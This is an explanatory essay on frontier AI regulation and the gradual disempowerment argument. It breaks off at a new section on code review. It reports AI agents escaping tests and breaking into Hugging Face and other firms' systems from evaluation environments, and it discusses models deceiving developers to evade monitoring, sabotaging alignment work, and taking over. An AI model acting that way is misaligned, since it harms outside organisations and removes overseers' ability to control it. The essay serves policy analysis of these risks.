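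The complaint also does not justify resuming before the safeguards are ready. Stanciuc notes that Altman and Pachocki have both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. An escaped agent is just as dangerous if a competitor's agents have escaped too. Rivals' actions matter more for a long pause, in which a company could lose its position, than for repairs that take a week or two.

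The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. Publishing perplexity would help a little, because companies could see roughly how fast the others were advancing, but it would not show whether a rival had closed the gaps in its network or read its monitoring alerts. To check this, Kaplan again proposed embedded evaluators. An organisation working inside several companies could tell each of them whether the others met the standard without revealing how their models worked.

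## What the law can stop: the EU AI Act, the White House Accord and US bills

Anthropic and OpenAI set the terms of their own pauses and could end them whenever they chose. A law could take that decision away from them and hold their competitors to the same terms. How much a law would slow a takeoff depends largely on whether it applies to training, internal deployment or release. Most rules governments have adopted so far have their strongest effect at release.

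| Rule | Where it acts | Who decides | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly release, with some duties during development | The company, then the European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly release, with reports to the state on internal use | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
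| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | The company | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Training and release | The company, its auditors and its board | None |
| Commerce Department order of June 2026 | Any access by foreigners, including employees | The Commerce Secretary | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |

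### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to do harm across the whole EU market. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

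A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists possible sources of this risk, including deception, resistance to having goals changed, and the ability to improve AI models without human help, so it also covers AI research done by AI.

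Each company divides a risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before continuing to develop, use or sell the model. In principle, this rule could stop a model at any stage, but the company sets the limit and makes the first judgment about whether a model has exceeded it.

The Commission has been able to check such judgments since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of the previous year's turnover. For a company earning about $65 billion a year, as Anthropic was in September, that would be almost $2 billion.

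### Whether the act covers a failed test

The first cases under these powers may concern models that were still in testing. The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so even a case opened in December would come about five months after that break-in.

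The EU may lack the authority under its AI Act to win a dispute with OpenAI or Anthropic over their escaped agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the act's reach. The act does not apply to a company's research, testing or development work on a model before it goes on the market, and both companies can argue that their agents escaped during such work.

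The Commission has two possible answers. The stronger may be that a developer has to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, so once the developer sells the model, the Commission can also examine how it handled the risks during development. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, since the agents attacked real companies, but the act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these attacks.

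That argument would not help with a model the company never sells. The act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the rules do not cover models used before release only for research, development and prototyping. A developer could therefore argue that a model it keeps for AI research is exempt until it is released. In a rapid takeoff driven by AI research, that model would be the most important one to regulate.

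### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is similar but will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a company to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a model.

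*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to verify it, so that later laws can be based on better information. This is sensible if there is time for later laws. Ziosi also writes that California has yet to address the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

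The definition of an incident determines what the states learn. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, while an early federal draft left these out. For most other incidents, the state laws require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. A model's escape from a test might therefore not count if it hurt nobody and the model hadn't deceived its developer.

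SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These could give officials useful warning of a gradual takeoff, but they would come far too slowly for the one in *AI 2027*, where at Agent-4's pace three months would bring some thirteen years of algorithmic progress. The fines are also small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes at its September rate of sales.

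### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its second training pause, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they agreed to establish:

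- Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team would check that the controls worked and that the company fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board would oversee the rest and receive the auditors' reports.

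The White House Accord applies during training, earlier than most release rules do. But it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and auditors assess whether a company's controls work, not whether they are strict enough. A company could therefore pass an audit with controls that respond only to an extreme emergency, as long as those controls worked.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". The text does allow for later laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That is faster than legislation usually moves,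 and companies may be embarrassed to break a public promise, but embarrassment is a weak deterrent for a company that thinks it is months from superintelligence.

### Eighteen days in June

A government can act much faster when it uses a power it already has. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. It could have let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

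After a single letter, Anthropic disabled both models, its best products, for everybody within a day because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud service said the same Friday that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions.

On 26 June, the department exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the order four days later, 18 days after issuing it (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

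The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department had long told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic complied immediately and the department soon withdrew the order, so the episode is better evidence that a company will obey such an order than that a court would uphold it.

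It also came only ten days after an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme with no basis in statute. The Center for American Progress now calls the reviews "voluntary" in name only, because companies have seen what the government can do to them. That month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The framework for the reviews was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

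The order took effect quickly, but it was much less encouraging as evidence that the government could stop a takeoff. It restricted internal deployment only by nationality. Anthropic's foreign staff lost the right to use the models for two weeks, but its American staff could have kept using them to build the next ones. Any slowdown in Anthropic's research would have been unintended.

### Three bills in Congress

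Three proposals in Congress would give the government clearer powers. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It would have independent organisations examine the companies but would set no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the original July version, which it favoured, would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. An earlier draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

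Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it would most clearly restrict releases, and it would write the administration's current informal practice into law. Independent organisations would again do the testing.

Of these measures, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would give the government the most oversight of work inside AI companies. Government evaluators would work within the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists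 civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The bill is also the first of these to deal directly with the speed of progress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could make companies follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent such research, and Narayanan, who doubts superintelligence, also wants to regulate it.

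One kind of bound limits capability growth, and the other limits the inputs to research. Anthropic's capability index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. A limit of 15 points a year would return the company to its earlier pace, whatever the source of the extra speed. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so CAISI might discover a breach only after the company had built a model that exceeded the limit. A limit on inputs, such as computing power for research, is easier to check while the work is going on, but better algorithms could let companies progress faster with the same inputs.

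Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but the Secretary would need to know about a danger to use it. If the embedded evaluators also had to wait 18 months, the government would rely until then on what companies and whistleblowers chose to tell it.

### Models that never go on sale

A rule that restricts the release of models can slow adoption without slowing the takeoff, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. If a regulator blocked a new model for six months, hospitals, banks and hackers would have to wait, but the model might already have helped to build its successor by the time the regulator approved it. People outside the company would see gradual adoption while capabilities inside it were rising fast.

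A ban on release could even speed up research slightly, because chips that would have served the new model's customers could run experiments instead. Kokotajlo guesses that about half of a leading company's computing power now goes to research. Moving another tenth of the company's total computing power from customers to experiments would give experiments 20 percent more, and by Greenblatt's formula software would improve about 9 percent faster. Lost sales would later slow research by leaving the company less money for chips.

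Companies are already holding models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic is doing with its new frontier models. There is a good case for this, because a model that never leaves the company cannot help an outsider design a pathogen, and a delay gives others time to fix software flaws the model could exploit.

Rules that stop a company from releasing a model may make that model more dangerous in other ways. Fewer outsiders can examine it, only a few executives can use a very powerful tool, and, as Christiano warned, someone may steal it anyway. Release rules would also have done little about the worst incidents so far, because none of them involved a customer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems from evaluation environments.

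A rule on internal deployment would cover these models. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, is the most direct attempt so far. It would impose a waiting period and cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could, very optimistically, gain about a year. That estimate depends on the size of the cap and the length of the wait, which the bill does not yet specify.

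Enforcement could be the weak point. Companies could choose how to count their own computing operations, so they could pick the method that made their research share look smallest. Only the state's attorney general could act against them. Fines would apply to each violation every day and could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But independent checks of the companies' figures would not begin until October 2028, a year and a half after the cap takes effect.

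### Legal time and takeoff time

| Legal step | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| From the Commerce Department's order to the shutdown of Anthropic's models | Less than a day |
| From the White House Accord to the deadline for hiring auditors | 3 months |
| From the introduction of SB 27 to its planned start | Just under 4 months |
| From the Hugging Face break-in to the first possible EU case | About 5 months |
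| From passage of the SAFE AI Act to most of its requirements | 18 months |
| From the AI Act's entry into force to enforcement of its general-purpose rules | 2 years |

Passing a law also takes time. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day, most of the requirements would not begin until July 2028.

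That would probably be too late to affect the automation of AI research if the AI Futures Project is right to expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo's median date is May 2027. Even if progress only stayed at the doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much improvement as three years did before.

The delay matters much less in a slow takeoff. If takeoff lasted ten years, a law that took effect 18 months in would still cover 85 percent of it, and legislators could revise it several times. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts would allow even more time. The bill's lead time therefore relies on takeoff being gradual, whether or not its sponsors see it that way.

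SB 27 would take effect on 1 April 2027, about a month before Kokotajlo's median date. A California bill normally needs a two-thirds vote in each house to take effect that early. Federal law could also block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, but the three newer bills leave this out.

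The Commerce Department's order suggests that Congress could shorten the delay by immediately giving a regulator the power to stop training or internal use, and leaving the detailed standards for later. A stop order needs far less preparation than a licensing system, but it also gives officials a great deal of discretion, which prompts many of the objections to regulation.

### The case against these laws

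Companies that help write the rules can shape them to suit themselves, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, and the law would override some state rules.

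Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for loss of control, because a model with the wrong goals could behave well for months. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of November, Amodei was publicly proposing that the government be able to block training and internal use as well.

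Costly rules can also lead to capture, because a trillion-dollar company can afford audits that would ruin a start-up and may welcome them for that reason. The laws partly avoid this by covering only the largest developers. SB 27, for instance, would cap only companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. But large companies object to oversight too. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that audits and data-sharing under the draft behind FRONTIER could expose trade secrets.

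Regulation can also deprive people of useful technology. In June, every customer lost access to Anthropic's two best models because a few posed a risk, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure had to wait two weeks for Mythos 5, which could have helped them find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This objection is strongest against release rules, since they keep finished products from people who would benefit. A limit on internal research also delays future products, but customers keep the ones they have.

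A third concern is that legislators may write rules before anyone understands the risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU scrambled to adapt its AI Act when generative models became prominent during negotiations. Thresholds such as the 10^25 training operations in both the AI Act and SB 27 also become outdated as algorithms improve.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set and revise the limits, so Congress would not have to predict how AI will develop. That only works if CAISI understands the models better than Congress does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every new frontier model. It suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of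 private assessors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports SB 27 but says he would not have supported it a year earlier, because he would have worried about officials applying such a law badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because AI may be less than a year from improving itself. Someone who expects a takeoff lasting decades can reasonably oppose the same bill, since a bad rule would do years of damage and there would be plenty of time to write a better one.

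## The argument that competition will remove human decision-makers

Having decades to write a better law helps only if people can still pass and enforce it. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this ability as companies, governments and individuals each hand decisions to AI because it makes them better or at lower cost. "Gradual" here means without a sudden break, so the process could take decades, or only a few years if AI improves quickly.

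### The steps of the argument

The argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, buying and campaigning, and the systems also need people to function. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep those people healthy, educated and fairly content. Cultures need people too, and ideas that left their followers unable to work or raise children have tended to die out.

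If AI did nearly every job better than people, companies could manage without workers, and governments could fund themselves with taxes from AI companies and keep order with automated police. A harmful ideology could spread even if it left its followers unable to do useful work, because their society would no longer depend on that work.

It is uncertain how much of people's influence rests on their usefulness. Rich countries support millions of pensioners who will never work again, which suggests that votes, laws and family ties also give people influence. But pensioners live among a majority whose work the state needs, and every country so far has had such a majority. States that rely on oil revenue are the nearest precedent. Some neglect their citizens, while Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, does not.

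Competition then rewards whoever hands the most decisions to AI. A manager who insists on understanding every decision will lose business to one who lets the AI decide. This pressure can begin long before AI does whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. Workers who refuse to use AI may lose out to these teams in the first stage, and those who use it may do less of their team's work each year.

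Finally, losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Voters can normally restrain companies, and workers and consumers can put pressure on governments. If people earn little, they have less money for political campaigns, and a government that listens to them less may not protect their incomes. If AI produces most of what they read and watch, they may also come to believe it should be in charge. These connections can also help people, since a strong democracy can repair an unfair economy. The argument therefore holds only if AI weakens at least one area faster than the others can repair it.

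Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than ever. If human income rose tenfold while the economy grew a thousandfold, people would be richer but receive a hundredth of their former share. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs or affect how the world treats them, and the paper compares their position to that of cattle on an industrial farm. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who are rich but powerless depend on the system continuing to provide for them.

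Neither is necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it.

### How dependence grows

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people might lose the means of restoring human control. In this scenario, AI begins with emails and routine administration, then runs projects, departments and supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Once some companies work at the speed AI allows, the rest need more AI to keep up. People forget how to do the work, and switching the systems off would end their livelihoods. Governments are in the same position with their armed forces, since a military without AI would be outmatched. Control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone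 having to seize power.

Their comparison is with the power grid, which no country can shut down without immense harm. But people can depend completely on the grid without losing control of it, because governments still regulate its prices, close its dirtiest plants and replace its managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction between dependence and loss of control, noting that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. AI is harder to keep under control than a grid because it could also be advising the regulator, drafting the rules and telling the public whether they work.

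### What a human check is worth

Competition could remove people from decisions even when their work is valuable. In a hypothetical example, an insurance company uses AI to decide claims. Human review costs $40 per decision and catches one error in every 200 decisions. Each uncaught error would cost the company $5,000 in appeals and lost customers, and would cost other people $10,000.

value of review per decision = cost of an error ÷ 200

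| Whose losses count | Cost of an error | Value of review | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's only | $5,000 | $25 | No |
| Everyone's | $15,000 | $75 | Yes |

The company drops the review and gains $15 per decision, while society as a whole loses $35. This can happen even if no one at the company is reckless or mistaken about the AI.

The result depends on how often the AI is wrong. If reviewers catch every error, the company will pay for reviewers only while the AI makes more than one error in 125 decisions, but society benefits from them until errors are rarer than one in 375. Between those rates, companies have a reason to remove a check that is still worth having. Below one in 375, removing it is right for everyone on these figures, so the example doesn't show that people should keep control of every decision.

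Liability changes the company's choice by making it pay for harm to others. If it had to pay for all of that harm, review would be worth $75 to the company. If it had to pay for 30 percent, it would break even, since $5,000 plus $3,000, divided by 200, is $40. But if only a quarter of the victims won compensation, review would be worth only $37.50, and the company would drop it. That could easily happen, because many people would never find out that an AI had made a mistake about them.

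Victims also need someone to sue who can afford to pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a special kind of company, the A-corp, whose assets governments could tax and redistribute. This would help with ordinary losses. But no court could compensate people for a permanent loss of control, so liability gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

A law could instead require a human review. If inspectors examined one decision in 100, the fine for skipping a review would have to exceed $1,500 to outweigh the $15 that the company saves. Such a rule works even when victims don't know they have been harmed. But the company could hire people to glance at each decision and approve it, which would keep humans in the process without having them decide anything. If a glance cost $4 and caught no errors, the company would spend $29 per decision, including its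 losses from errors, rather than the $40 that a proper review costs.

A rival that the rule doesn't cover renews the pressure to drop human review. It skips the review, loses $25 per decision to its errors, and can undercut the regulated company by $15 per decision, or $15 million on a million decisions a year. As customers switch, more decisions go unreviewed, and the regulated company gains a reason to lobby for repeal. AI developers make much the same complaint about pausing while their rivals continue. A government can reduce the problem by applying the rule to every company that sells in its market, wherever it is based, but the country's exporters will still compete with unregulated rivals abroad.

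The $40 also leaves out the cost of waiting. If the rest of the business ran at the speed of AI, pausing for a human reviewer might lose the company another $40 in sales. Review would then cost $80, and even full liability would not be enough to make the company keep it. If the customers go to a competitor, society loses much less than the company, so the review might still be worthwhile for everyone else.

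### How the pressure weakens safeguards

The example assumes that reviewers stay equally good at their job, but people who rarely make decisions themselves may get worse at judging them. If the insurance reviewers came to miss half the errors they used to catch, they would catch an error in only one of every 400 decisions, and their work would be worth only $37.50 to society. Dropping them would then seem right even to a regulator who counted everybody's losses, because earlier reliance on AI had made them worse at the job. Programmers who review AI-written code already face a version of this problem.

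Whole institutions can lose skills in the same way. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that move their analysts from long-term prevention to one visible crisis after another, until nobody is left who can do the prevention work without AI. Rebuilding that expertise would then compete for funding with AI systems that already seem to do the job. In Sahoo's simulation, common remedies such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. These dates depend on the assumptions of a speculative model, so they are not reliable forecasts. The mechanism is more plausible, and governments could look for signs of it in their staffing records.

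Human oversight also becomes harder as the number of decisions grows. If each review takes half an hour, checking a million decisions a year requires about 250 full-time reviewers, and checking ten million requires 2,500. A company is more likely to check a sample or use another AI than to hire that many people. The second AI may have the same blind spots as the first, particularly if one developer trained both. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would have the same problem, because they would need AI to search the records of millions of experiments.

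People who profit from automation will defend it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of entrepreneurs, employees and service firms whose livelihoods depend on AI's continued growth. Governments could join it too. For example, a government that paid for pensions by taxing AI companies would lose revenue whenever it restricted them.

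Dependence on AI would also make emergency powers harder to use. Customers managed without Anthropic's two best models during the Commerce Department's order in June. If hospitals, banks and electricity suppliers could no longer operate without those models, the same order might do more immediate harm than the danger that prompted it. Officials would still have the legal power to stop the models, but they would be much less willing to use it.

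### Why more time might not help

A gradual takeoff gives this process longer to work. In a takeoff of a few months, most organisations would hardly have begun to reorganise around AI, and people would still know how to do their jobs. Over twenty years, a generation could grow up without learning how to do those jobs. A slower takeoff also leaves more time for rival developers to catch up, which increases the competition that the argument depends on. There might also never be a moment that called for an emergency response. If institutions handed over a tenth of their remaining human decisions every year, no single year would seem dramatic, but people would make only 35 percent of the original decisions after ten years and 12 percent after twenty.

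Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's papers on a software explosion, draws the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He thinks most of the work on a gradual loss of influence can wait, because people would have time to study the problem as it developed, with much better AI to help them. A sudden takeover might be obvious only once it was too late, and powerful opponents would resist any response.

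Waiting to learn more about the danger is reasonable if people keep the means to act while they learn. On Kulveit's account, they lose those means in the meantime. Workers and voters have the most influence early on, when companies and governments still need them, but they will understand the danger best after that need has faded. It makes sense to delay detailed solutions, which would otherwise rest on guesses about future AI, but less sense to delay protecting the skills and legal powers that any later solution would need.

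### Owners, voters and advisers

Davidson also doubts the economic part of the argument. People would lose their wages, but some would still own shares, land and computer chips. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between AIs that anyone could copy might push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Davidson expects a small number of people to gain enormous power, which he considers a serious risk but a different one from everyone losing power.

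Property protects people only as long as a state enforces it. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments or a public payment cannot. Ownership can also outlast control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. The history of monarchy supports the idea that formal authority can become empty, but not the idea that its holders would fail to notice. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed after fighting to keep their power, and many later monarchs gave way because they knew what had happened to the others.

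Voters have formal authority too. *How to Count AIs* points out that they could forbid AI in critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behaviour. They could also require developers to train their models in different ways, so that the economy did not depend on many AIs with the same goals. A legislature could pass any of these measures today, but doing so would be harder once legislators relied on AI to tell them what the law was and how to change it.

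The most important disagreement is about how likely people are to lose power even if AI is aligned. Davidson argues that a few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies, and that truthful AI assistants would warn them if they were about to lose control. These leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so they should be able to cooperate. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that letting aligned AI make decisions could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

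The outcome depends heavily on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that faithfully served a ministry might protect the ministry's budget and authority against the minister and the public. If it served the president personally, the country might become a dictatorship. Good advice also doesn't guarantee action, as decades of scientific warnings about climate change have shown. If the safest AI is slower or more expensive, companies face the same choice as the insurer, and some will buy a less safe one even though a solution exists.

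Davidson tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AIs do not seek power, but they sometimes pursue worthless goals of their own. People who tolerate this get ahead, adopt beliefs that justify it, and prefer AIs that play down the risks. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and own less of the economy every year. Davidson doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for so long, since millions of AIs would be researching alignment throughout. They would probably either solve the problem or sabotage the work, and if they sabotaged it, the danger would be a conventional takeover.

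His reply is persuasive against the claim that nobody would keep control, but it is much less reassuring for people with little wealth or authority. If a few hundred owners and officials kept their power, everyone else could still lose their jobs, their bargaining power and eventually their say in government, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition, whereas earlier technological upheavals provoked a lot of it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly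 to win rules on the use of AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier generations.

Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way in every country, because the European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over its companies. The expectation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval that changed how AI developed before such systems arrived, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". On this view, a prediction of disempowerment could help prevent it by alarming enough people.

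These are good reasons to doubt that human influence will decline smoothly until none is left, but weaker reasons to expect a good outcome. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters could win concessions because the studios needed scripts, and AI may take away that kind of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-assisted security forces could contain a late revolt, and Jedlička accepts that a suppressed uprising could strengthen the existing order. Differences between countries may not last either. A country that kept people in charge of important decisions, like the insurer that pays for review, would have to compete with others that did not.

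Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while employers still need their workers. Jedlička's criticism improves the theory by drawing attention to this timing, but gradual disempowerment could still continue for years before unrest interrupted it.

### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments first track how much of the economy and of cultural life depends on AI, and how much influence people still have over important decisions. Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the income from AI to support people. Other measures, such as faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individual citizens, would make people more effective. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on keeping a whole society aligned with human interests,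 since making each AI obey its owner would not be enough.

The measurements are the easiest to defend, because they would be useful even if the theory were wrong. Like the insurance rule, the limits would put a country at a disadvantage to its rivals if it adopted them alone. Davidson also warns that it could be a grave mistake to keep people in charge after strong evidence that AI is aligned and more competent. Sahoo would still reserve certain high-impact decisions for people, even if they decide more slowly and less well, because a society that never practises governing itself will forget how.

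As a cheaper compromise, the insurer could have people review a random sample of its decisions. Reviewing 5 percent would cut the average cost of review from $40 to $2 per decision. If the insurer made a million decisions a year, people would review 50,000 of them. At a rate of one error in 400, reviewers who caught every error would find about 125. That would be enough to notice if the AI got much worse, and the work would keep some reviewers in practice. The insurer could also add known errors to the sample to measure how many the reviewers miss.

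Sampling would leave 95 percent of the errors uncorrected, so it suits decisions where a single mistake is tolerable. It also doesn't ensure that the company could switch the AI off. The company could test this by running part of its work without AI for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators. If staff could not cope, the company would still have time to train them before it depended on the AI completely.

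## Human review of AI-written code

Software is the best place so far to look for pressure to replace human decisions, because AI adoption has gone furthest there. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves. Anthropic found that the share of projects showing signs of these agents had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Programming also has a formal step where a person decides whether the work takes effect.

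In code review, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept it into the shared code. Another programmer reads the change, may ask for corrections, and approves or rejects it. After approval, someone merges the change, which makes it part of the program. Review catches mistakes that the author overlooked and leaves at least two people who understand each part of the code. If AI wrote the change, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

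### An order to double output

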